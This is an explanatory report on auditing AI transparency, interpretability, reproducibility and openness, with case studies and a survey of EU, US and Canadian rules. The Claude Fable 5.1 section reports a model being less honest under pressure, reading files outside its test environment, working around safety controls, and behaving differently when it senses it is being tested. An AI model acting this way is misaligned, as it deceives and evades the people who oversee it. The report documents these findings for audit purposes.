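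ISO/IEC's 2025 specification uses "explainability" as the umbrella term because regulations require similar things under different names, and the specification is meant to help people comply whichever term a regulation uses. A lender subject to one law about "interpretable" models and another about "explainable" decisions can consult the same catalogue of methods for both.

The drawback is that the umbrella term covers both a points table and a neural network with a post-hoc explanation tool. If an auditor reports only that a system is "explainable", readers can't tell which of these the lender has, and therefore whether the explanations might misrepresent the model. The specification treats post-hoc methods and inherently interpretable components separately, so an auditor can avoid the problem by naming the method.

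*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, uses "transparency" as an umbrella term for traceability, reproducibility, explainability and auditability. This grouping is useful because it reminds auditors that explanations are of limited use without records to check them against.

But the catalogue lets an assessor skip examining a whole dimension in detail when a failure there could do little damage. For a camera system that finds scratches on car doors, an assessor might decide that transparency matters little because the workers need no explanations, and so fail to notice that nobody can repeat the system's test results. Poretschkin and colleagues separate the risks to users, experts and auditability, which should help, but only if the assessor considers all three before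 dismissing the dimension.

In *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022) put transparency and explainability under "openness", and make interpretability and reproducibility part of transparency. They arrange values in a circle, with values in tension on opposite sides. Openness is opposite a group that contains privacy, security and performance.

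The circle makes some real conflicts easy to see, such as the one between publishing loan records and protecting borrowers. But Yurrita and colleagues describe openness as making a system's components and specifications more accessible to the public. An auditor who uses this definition might overlook confidential access, which can let a competent person examine the records without making them public. The circle also places performance opposite explainability, which suggests a trade-off with accuracy that Rudin disputes for many kinds of data.

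### How far official documents agree about transparency

Even documents that use the same word, "transparency", require different things. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency* (Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues) compared seven documents published between 2019 and 2024, including the EU's AI Act, the ethics guidelines from the European Commission's expert group, ISO/IEC's vocabulary standard, and an earlier version of the Fraunhofer catalogue.

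The team asked 24 questions about each document, such as whether it relates transparency to training data and whether it names auditors as an audience. At least two members read each document and answered "yes", "no" or "unclear". A larger group settled disagreements, and chose "unclear" when it could not agree.

No two of the seven documents had fully compatible conceptions of transparency. They agreed that different audiences need different information, and all named users as an audience. But only four explicitly named testing or auditing organisations, and only two specifically addressed regulators and other public authorities. Six counted explanations of particular outputs as part of transparency, all except a system design standard that is not specific to AI.

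A finding that a system is "transparent" therefore means little unless the auditor states which document it is based on. The lender could meet the requirements of a document concerned mainly with users and still have prepared nothing for its auditor.

Genovesi and colleagues call their comparison a pilot study, and they had to use judgement in their answers because many of the documents are vague. They did not include the newer and more detailed ISO/IEC 12792. They also counted a document as defining transparency if it defined a closely related term, such as explainability, and used it in much the same sense. With a stricter rule, they might have found even less agreement.

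They also observe that an organisation can implement the parts of transparency independently. It can use different means to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system, explain to auditors how the system processes its inputs, and document the training data. An organisation that has done one of these may not have done the others, which is a good reason to assess them separately.

### When to merge the criteria and when to separate them

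Merging the criteria makes requirements shorter and easier to remember, and newcomers may find one word less daunting than five. It also reflects how the same evidence can serve several purposes. For example, a log of the lender's model versions helps an auditor check the lender's disclosures and repeat its results.

Separate assessments can miss conflicts between criteria. NIST warns that addressing characteristics individually will not ensure that a system is trustworthy, because improving one can make another worse. If one specialist recommends publishing the loan records for openness and another recommends withholding them for privacy, someone has to notice the conflict.

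Dependence between criteria is a reason to read the findings together, but not to combine them into one. Suppose a lender sends applicants clear and accurate letters explaining its decisions but has lost its training data. An auditor who gives a single grade for "transparency" might call the system satisfactory, which would hide the fact that nobody can repeat the training. With separate findings, the lender would know that it can leave the letters alone but needs to start keeping its data.

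An auditor can still group the findings under whichever heading a law or contract uses. They should then state which criteria the heading covers and give a conclusion on each.

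## Four systems judged on all five criteria

AI systems often meet some of the five criteria and fail others. COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use, probably has a simple formula, but its developer keeps it secret. Anthropic documents Claude Fable 5.1 at great length but does not release its weights. Google lets anyone download Gemma 4 31B but not its training data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has released the data, code and weights of Olmo 3 Think 32B, but nobody can follow how it produces its answers.

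### COMPAS

The US company Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed COMPAS to help courts and prisons judge how likely people are to reoffend. The best-studied version is the 1-to-10 general recidivism score that Broward County, Florida, used in 2013 and 2014.

The full questionnaire has 137 items, but Equivant says that only six inputs go into the risk score. The company's guide for practitioners gives the form of a related formula, which predicts violent reoffending:

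score = −(w₁ × age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × education and work problems) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)

Each w is a weight that the company keeps secret. Anyone who had the weights could calculate this score by hand. The general score may be just as easy to follow, but an auditor who has not seen its formula should not judge its interpretability.

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared Broward County's scores with whether people reoffended in the two years after they were scored. They counted a person as having reoffended if police arrested that person again.

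| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those who did not reoffend whom COMPAS had rated medium or high risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Share of those rated medium or high risk who reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica emphasised the top row, and Northpointe replied with figures like those in the bottom row, which differ much less between the two groups. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When reoffending rates differ between groups, an imperfect score cannot give both groups the same share of correct warnings and the same rates of both kinds of error. Publishing the weights would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which comparison shows whether a score is fair.

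ProPublica also published its data and code, which made its audit easier to reproduce than the scores. In 2019 Matias Barenstein used those files to show that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in the data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. The mistake does not affect the top row, which counts only people who did not reoffend.

The secrecy mattered more to Eric Loomis. A Wisconsin judge sentenced him to six years in prison in 2013 after considering his COMPAS scores, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the company calculated it. The state's Supreme Court rejected his appeal in July 2016, partly because he could check the answers that went into the score and partly because the judge had other reasons for the sentence. For future cases, the court required a written warning that the formula is secret and that studies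 had questioned how the tool treats minority offenders.

Checking the answers would have let Loomis find a wrong date of birth, but not a mistake in the calculation. Rudin describes how a parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with a nearly perfect record, because of an incorrectly calculated COMPAS score. He had little chance of finding out how the score was produced.

The secrecy also seems to have bought little accuracy. The three-rule list that Rudin and her colleagues found about as accurate, using the Broward County data, predicts that someone will reoffend if any of these is true:

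- He is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was right 67% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS. Both are wrong about a third of the time, so a readable rule is not necessarily a good reason to keep someone in prison, though a defendant could at least check it.

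For an auditor, the most serious failure is that outsiders cannot recalculate an individual's score. A high mark for simplicity could hide this failure in an overall rating, even though a simple formula does not help people who cannot see it.

### Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. It is more than 200 pages long and also covers Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but customers can still use 5.1.

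Anthropic reports many results in the card that are unflattering to the model. Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and during an external test it exploited a flaw to read files outside its test environment. In rare cases, it worked around safety controls while Anthropic staff were using it. One of the chemical weapons experts who rated how much the model helped them gave it 0 out of 4.

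The card also helps an auditor define what to test. When Anthropic's filters flag a request to Fable 5.1, most versions of the product pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An auditor who asks Fable 5.1 about hacking may therefore be testing Opus 4.8 without realising it.

Anthropic discloses much less about how it made the model. It describes the training data in one paragraph as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the size, architecture, training data and training methods of the earlier Fable 5 as undisclosed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in this part of the 5.2 card.

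A developer can disclose a figure and still leave out what readers most need to know. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals linked a sense of being tested to a concrete choice in 35% of audit conversations with Mythos 5.1 and 43% with Mythos 5.2. But as cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the 5.2 card gives little idea of how this changed the model's behaviour, so readers cannot tell how far good conduct in the tests predicts good conduct elsewhere.

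Repeating the tests is harder than reading about them. Berriche and colleagues describe a test score as the result of five stages:

score = combine(mark(run(model, prompt(questions))))

When Berriche and colleagues standardised the choices at each stage across eight cybersecurity tests, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in at least one test's ranking. For three tests in Anthropic's card, an outsider lacks something needed for at least one stage.

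| Test | What the model has to do | What an ordinary customer lacks |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome | Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off |
| RNA design | Learn from a few measurements which RNA sequences work well, then design better ones | The sequences and measurements, which are unpublished |
| CoBench | Find the causes of faults that Anthropic's engineers once solved | Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages |

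Keeping the RNA sequences private makes sense because a model cannot have memorised unpublished answers. Dyno Therapeutics, which supplied the sequences, also marked the results, so Anthropic did not mark its own model's work. CoBench offers outsiders neither advantage, because Anthropic supplied the problems and another model did the marking. For some of the weapons tests, Anthropic used an earlier version of the model that lacked the usual safeguards and that it does not sell.

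Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by a Norwegian research centre, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results in Anthropic's June system card. It found similar limits in cards from OpenAI and Google, and judged that Anthropic disclosed more than either about comparisons with competitors and about test questions that had leaked into the training data. The review also criticised Anthropic for a safeguard that weakened the model on some advanced tasks without telling users. Anthropic revised the card two days after publishing it, including its account of safeguards on AI development, so an auditor should record the versions of both the card and the model.

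Outside testers can fill only part of the gap. METR, which assesses what AI models can do, had ten working days with Mythos 5.1 and ran a few tests of its own, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. For the next model, METR (2026) tested a snapshot called "Model 3 Early" and let Anthropic review and edit its summary before approving the text. This is useful evidence from a separate organisation, but it is not a repeat of Anthropic's tests.

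Reproducing results becomes even harder once a model is retired. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Fable 5.1 will stay available until at least 1 September 2027. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, and requests to the model fail after retirement. In February 2026, it retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the subject of the best-known hint test of 2025, from its own service. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access for comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to offer old models again, but until it does, only Anthropic can rerun them.

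Access can also stop without warning. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after publishing its card, to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's notice about this from a later model's standing instructions.

Even while a model is available, its individual answers can vary, and customers can no longer reduce this variation with the temperature setting. An outsider could still run a public test on Fable 5.1 many times and get a similar average, but that would not reproduce the main safety results. An auditor should worry most about this failure. Yet a long and candid card would earn Anthropic a high mark for transparency, which could easily offset the failure in an overall score.

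### Gemma 4 31B

Google released Gemma 4 31B in April 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, change and share it. More capable open-weight models exist, but the evidence on whether others can repeat this one's answers is unusually direct. Suzuki got identical answers from it on every run once the order of additions was fixed.

The model has about 31 billion weights, which take up about 62 gigabytes at two bytes each. An auditor can store it on an ordinary disk, although running it takes a powerful graphics processor. Google cannot retire that copy, so another auditor with similar equipment can repeat the tests later. The auditor can also keep the test questions on their own computer, so the questions can stay useful for testing later versions.

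Google has not released Gemma's training data. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* describes releases like this as only partially transparent. An auditor who worries that Gemma was trained on a public test can write new questions, but these would not show whether the data included people's medical details or which groups it left out.

The missing data would matter most to an auditor, but the model's repeatable answers could obscure that gap in an overall score. Those answers are valuable evidence of what the model does, but not of where its abilities came from. The model's internal workings are also opaque.

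### Olmo 3 Think 32B

Ai2, a non-profit research institute, released Olmo 3 Think 32B in November 2025. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, written by a member of the project, lists the full training data, code, intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights from different points in training), training logs and a technical report among the released materials. VentureBeat reports that the licence is Apache 2.0, the same as Gemma's. Ai2 released Olmo 3.1 in December 2025, but anyone who downloaded the earlier version can keep using it.

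With these materials, people can retrain the model from scratch, as Wolfe points out in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*. Ai2's technical report puts the training at about 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 processors. At $2 an hour for each processor, the cost is

1,024 × 56 × 24 × $2 ≈ $2.75 million

This cost excludes staff and failed attempts. Few auditors could afford it to check one model, and an auditor should not report that the training is reproducible just because someone could afford to try. A cheaper check would be to start from one checkpoint, repeat a short stretch of the training and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Repeating 1% of the run would cost about $27,500 in processor time. The auditor would have to decide beforehand how large a difference to accept, because small rounding differences can build up over billions of calculations.

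Even an auditor who never retrains anything can search the training data for test questions or personal information, which is impossible with Gemma. Ai2 also offers OlmoTrace, a tool that Data Phoenix describes as tracing the model's behaviour back to specific training data. OlmoTrace finds passages in the data that match the model's words. A match shows that the model could have learned a phrase from a passage, but not that the passage caused the answer.

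Some descriptions of Olmo overstate what openness provides. The Decoder writes that users can see exactly how the model reaches its conclusions because it writes out its reasoning. But the hint tests on other models showed that written reasoning can omit the information that changed the answer. In *Open by design*, Ai2 (2026) argues that researchers without the weights, data and methods are "left studying a black box". This is true of closed models, but even with all three published, Olmo's 32 billion weights are about as hard to interpret as Gemma's.

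Olmo's opacity is its most serious failure for an auditor who has to establish how it makes decisions. It is also easy to overlook, because Ai2 has released so much that a reader may assume someone understands the model.

### Comparing the verdicts

| | COMPAS general recidivism score (2013–14) | Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Gemma 4 31B (April 2026) | Olmo 3 Think 32B (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
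| **Transparency** | Partly met: defendants can see the answers but not the weights | Partly met: much on behaviour, little on training | Partly met: weights and documents, but not the data | Met for researchers |
| **Explainability** | Not met for defendants | Not shown: its written reasons may be incomplete | Not shown, though auditors can run their own tests | Not shown, though auditors can run their own tests |
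| **Interpretability** | No verdict: probably simple, but secret | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| **Reproducibility** | Not met: outsiders cannot recalculate a score | Not met for single answers or the main safety tests | Partly met: answers but not training | Partly met: materials available, but full retraining not shown |
| **Openness** | Not met | Not met | Partly met: weights but not data | Met |
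| **Most serious failure** | Nobody outside can check a person's score | Outsiders cannot repeat the main safety tests | Nobody outside can inspect the training data | Nobody can follow how it decides |

If a buyer combined these verdicts into a single score, with two points for each criterion met, one for each partly met and none for the rest, Fable would get 1 point, Gemma would get 3 and Olmo would get 5. COMPAS's score would depend on how the buyer treated its missing verdict on interpretability. If the buyer counted it as a failure, COMPAS would get 1 point, the same as Fable. If the buyer assumed that the secret formula is as simple as it seems, COMPAS would get 3, the same as Gemma.

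Changing the points would not solve this, because different buyers need different things. A hospital that wants to search the training data for patients' details should choose Olmo over Gemma, and a researcher who only needs to reproduce a model's answers could use either. A court that wants a judge to be able to follow every step should reject Olmo, even though it has the highest total.

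## What laws and supervisors require

Buyers can decide which of the five criteria matter most to them, but laws and supervisors set some minimum requirements. Many laws require companies to disclose information and explain decisions, while hardly any require an interpretable model. The rules address reproducibility mainly through duties to keep logs and validate models, and they treat openness mainly as a reason to exempt developers from other duties.

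### Which rules apply, and since when

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, divides most duties between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them. If the lender does business in the EU and bought its scoring model from a vendor, the vendor is the provider and the lender is the deployer. Annex III of the Act lists scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, along with uses in areas such as hiring and education.

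Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few weeks before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards were late and many countries had not finished setting up enforcement bodies. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies had by then published only one of the standards, on quality management. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law. Until the others appear, competent auditors could disagree about what the Act's vaguer phrases require.

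Other rules come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), US credit law, bank supervisors in the US and Canada, and three US states.

| Rule | Who has to comply | Applies from | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: information about automated decisions | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | 25 May 2018 | Data protection authorities, courts |
| AI Act, Article 53: general-purpose models | Model providers | 2 August 2025 | The EU's AI Office |
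| AI Act, Article 50: notices and marks | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2026 | National authorities, AI Office |
| AI Act, Article 86: right to an explanation | Deployers | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably later in practice | National authorities, AI Office |
| AI Act, Articles 11–13: documents, logs, instructions | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | National authorities, AI Office |
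| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act: reasons for refusal | Lenders | The 1970s | Federal regulators, courts |
| US model-risk guidance | Banks (not legally binding) | 17 April 2026 | Bank supervisors |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Federally regulated financial institutions | 1 May 2027 | Canada's financial supervisor |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 1 January 2026 | State attorney general |
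| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 | State authorities |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Independent auditors, state authorities |

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the vendor lawfully sells even one copy of its scoring model on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

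The amendments do not define how much change is significant, which matters for a lender that retrains its model every month. An auditor therefore has to establish the model's history before deciding which articles to use as criteria.

### What companies must disclose

The simplest disclosure duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's summary of Article 50, providers must design systems so that users know this, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Deployers must tell people about deepfakes, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and unreviewed AI-written text on matters of public interest. Providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with lower limits for small companies.

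These notices reveal that a system is AI, but almost nothing about how it works. They also do little for loan applicants, who fill in a form and never interact with the scoring model. Article 26 will help them more because, once it applies, deployers must tell people when they use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about them.

The vendor will have to give the lender much more information. Article 13, in the European Commission's published text, requires instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that deployers can understand. They must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and the human oversight it needs. Where appropriate, they must also specify the input data, which might have stopped the lender from sending monthly income to a model designed for yearly income. Because the instructions must be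 correct, a vendor that falsely denied using postcodes would breach the article even if its documents covered every required item.

Authorities are entitled to the most detail. Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before it puts a high-risk system on the market, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system complies with the Act. Annex IV lists its contents, including the system's general logic, what it is designed to optimise, where the training data came from and how people labelled them. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission still has to draw up. Applicants have no right to see this documentation.

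For general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, Article 53 also distinguishes between recipients:

- **Authorities** can request technical documentation on how the provider trained and tested the model.
- **Companies that build on the model** must get enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act themselves. The provider may protect its trade secrets.
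- **The public** gets a summary of the content used for training, which follows the AI Office's template.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. A company could satisfy the authorities and its business customers and still publish very little. This is one reason a low score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which counts only public information, does not show that a company has broken the law.

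### What frontier developers must publish

US states have concentrated on the developers of the largest models. California's SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. When they release a new one, they must publish a report listing its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments for each new model. The summary must state whether outside evaluators took part and to what extent.

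SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and penalties can reach $1 million per violation. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Investigators who obtain the full version can compare it with the published one.

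New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers will have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, while California allows 15 days. The Illinois law is similar but also requires yearly independent audits.

All three laws mainly concern safety and do not require developers to explain why a frontier model produced a particular output.

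### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The most detailed ruling on explanations came from the EU's Court of Justice on 27 February 2025, in a case against the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment indicated that she might not be able to pay. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her.

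The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU's Court of Justice held that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough.

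The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the woman how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is called a counterfactual explanation. The lender might therefore comply by telling an applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had owed £9,000 instead of £14,000.

But the words "actually applied" rule out a mere justification, such as a letter that cites an applicant's debts when the model rejected her because of her postcode. An auditor who uses the ruling as a criterion should test both whether applicants can understand the letters and whether the letters give the real reasons for the decisions.

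Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A country may not make a rule that trade secrets always justify refusing a request, which put an Austrian provision in doubt.

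This procedure lets someone independent examine a secret method without publishing it. It would have addressed part of Eric Loomis's complaint that the COMPAS formula was secret. Its weakness is cost. The woman was disputing a €10 contract, and few people would take such a case to the EU's highest court.

### Reasons for refusal in US credit law

US lenders have long had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, they must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to get them. "You did not reach our minimum score" is not specific enough.

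The official commentary on the rules requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. So US law, like the EU court, requires a rationale rather than a justification, though neither uses those terms. The commentary also states that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

US law does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. The lender can therefore give "too much debt" as a reason without saying how much less she would have needed to owe. European applicants may get a more useful answer, but they usually have to ask for it, while US lenders must give reasons, or offer to give them, after every refusal.

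### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 adds a second European right. It applies when a deployer uses the output of an Annex III system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and that person considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can require the deployer to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

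This right can cover decisions that the GDPR's rule on fully automated decisions misses, such as a refusal by a loan officer who saw the model's score but made up her own mind. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, argues that the article may have limited practical effect because the GDPR overshadows it and it covers only high-risk systems.

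It is also unclear how much the explanation must contain. On a narrow reading, the lender could write, "Our model gave you 512 points, we require 540, and a loan officer confirmed the refusal." This letter describes the model's role and the main elements of the decision, but not why the score was 512. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The letter would fail that test because the applicant could not tell whether the model had used a wrong figure.

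Even the starting date is uncertain in practice. The 2026 amendments did not postpone Article 86, so it formally applies from 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply to Annex III uses until December 2027. A lender could reasonably argue that it has no high-risk system until then. The exception for older systems also extends to deployers, so someone refused a loan on the basis of an unchanged older model may never gain the Article 86 right. Until a court decides these points, an auditor can rely on the GDPR with more confidence.

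### When the firm that must explain lacks the evidence

Article 86 requires the deployer to explain, but the provider usually knows more about the model. Article 13 only partly closes this gap. It requires the provider's instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. If the system has no such ability, the provider may have nothing to describe, but a lender that uses the system still owes the applicant an explanation.

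The Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem under the GDPR in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it, which puts the duty to explain on the agency. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the agency would have no duty to give one and the bank would generally not have the information.

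If the lender runs the vendor's model on its own computers, the vendor may never handle the applicant's data, so the lender has to answer the applicant under the GDPR as well.

The lender can produce and check counterfactuals without the vendor's secrets by rerunning applications, if the vendor's contract allows such tests. These counterfactuals may not be enough to describe the principles the model applied. A careful lender would therefore ask for test access, feature descriptions and notice of each new version before buying the model, while it still has some bargaining power.

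The gap is wider if the lender adapts a general chatbot to score loans. The AI Act will then treat the lender as the system's provider, because the lender has turned a general system into a high-risk one. The lender will have to write the technical documentation, including descriptions of training data it has never seen.

The amended Article 25 requires the chatbot's maker, as the original provider, to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the lender, as the new provider, technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the maker has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The lender would then have all the provider's duties but no right under Article 25 to the maker's help. If it cannot get the evidence another way, it should not use the chatbot to score loans.

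Unlike the lender, a national authority has the right to ask the AI Office to obtain information about the general-purpose model inside a high-risk system if it cannot finish investigating the system without it. *Article 75.3*, as copied on myctrl.tools, requires the AI Office to supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days.

### Why almost no rule requires a readable model

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This is closer to NIST's sense of "interpretability" than to the usual one, because a loan officer needs to know what a score of 512 means but not how the model calculated it.

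Annex IV goes somewhat further by requiring the provider to document the general logic of its algorithms and the relevance of different parameters. The provider of a large neural network can do this in general terms even if it cannot trace how the model produced a particular score. None of these laws includes Rudin's proposal to forbid an opaque model where an interpretable one performs equally well.

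In SR 11-7, issued in 2011, the US Federal Reserve told banks to document models in enough detail for people unfamiliar with them to understand how they operate. A bank could easily meet that standard for a points table. A bank with a neural network could describe its inputs, structure and training, but it was a matter of judgement whether readers could then understand how the model operated.

US regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 with guidance that leaves out generative and agentic AI. Such guidance was written for models like the lender's old points table. If an American bank replaced the table with a language model, its examiners could no longer rely on that guidance, even though the language model is more opaque. The bank would still have to manage the risk and give refused applicants accurate reasons, but with less specific direction on how to do it.

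Canada's Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, has a broader scope and includes AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model. The guideline does not forbid opaque models, but it calls for institutions to match their controls to each model's risk, so a bank should expect closer scrutiny of an opaque model that decides on loans than of one that sorts emails.

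### Reproducibility through logs and validation

None of these laws gives outsiders a general right to repeat a developer's results. The AI Act comes closest, because Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the systems after their sale and oversee their operation.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, the article lists what the system must log, including the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for credit scoring. A vendor could therefore argue that logs of errors, version changes and unusual patterns comply, even if nobody could use them to reconstruct an applicant's score.

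Deployers may also delete logs before an auditor needs them. They have to keep them for at least six months, as FireTail's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026) explains. If an applicant refused on 3 March complains in October, the lender might already have lawfully deleted the record, unless another law required the lender to keep it longer. The provider has to keep the technical documentation for ten years, so an auditor could know exactly how the provider designed version 4 but have no evidence of what the system did to this applicant.

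A second team could use the technical documentation to repeat the provider's tests. The documentation must identify software versions, describe the testing procedures and data, and include test logs and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. However, the Act does not require anyone to repeat the tests, and it does not specify how closely the results must agree.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to maintain consistent accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system whose average accuracy stays steady could arguably comply even if some applicants would get a different decision on a second run. Buyers who need stable individual decisions should therefore require them explicitly in the contract.

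Banking supervisors rely mainly on validation. Under SR 11-7, people who had not developed a model were supposed to test its reasoning, monitor it and compare its predictions with what happened. Guideline E-23 likewise includes a review before an institution starts using a model, and monitoring afterwards. Validators may well rerun the original calculations, so validation is the closest thing to a routine reproducibility check in any of these regimes. But validators can also approve a model on other evidence, and the public rarely sees their reports.

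### Openness as a ground for exemption

These laws do not require companies to release their models, but the AI Act exempts some open releases from its other requirements in three ways.

The Act does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, fall under a prohibition or need the notices in Article 50. The rules on credit scoring would therefore still apply to the lender's vendor if it published its model.

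Article 53 exempts providers of general-purpose models from writing the technical documentation for authorities and the information for companies that build on the model if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and if their licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. They must still publish the training summary and have a copyright policy.

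Suppliers of tools and components for high-risk systems must agree in writing with the systems' providers what information and technical access they will give. Those who publish free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

The second exemption requires much less than the Open Source Initiative does, since it can cover models released without training code or a detailed description of the data. It still excludes some models that people call open. The Commission's 2025 guidelines disqualify licences that limit use to research or, as Meta's Llama licences do, require companies with very many users to get separate permission.

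Models with systemic risk cannot use this exemption at all. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ai2's figures for Olmo 3 Think 32B, 56 days on 1,024 processors, allow a rough check. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second for each processor, close to the hardware's peak in a common format for training, the total is

1,024 × 56 × 24 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 5 × 10²⁴

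This is half the threshold, and hardware runs well below its peak speed in actual training. On these figures, Olmo would not be presumed to have systemic risk.

The case for exempting such a model is that Ai2 has already published more than the documentation would contain, and outsiders can test the weights. The case is weaker for a company that releases only weights and a few pages about architecture and use. The exemption then removes the documents that an authority would need most, because nobody can recover the developer's testing procedures from the weights. A lender that builds on the model also loses a source of information.

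The lender might still ask for a written agreement on information and access, because the third exemption does not cover general-purpose models. It is unclear how such an agreement should work for a model that anyone can download without contacting its developer.

Developers who adapt an open model do not automatically take on the duties of a model provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that not every modification creates a new model, and that those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional cases. This spares small developers a lot of paperwork, but it may also mean that nobody has a complete account of how a model was made after several rounds of adaptation.

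### Who checks

For most Annex III uses, including credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system before selling it. Only the biometric systems listed there may need an assessment by an outside body. The lender's auditor should therefore not treat the provider's declaration of conformity as an independent opinion.

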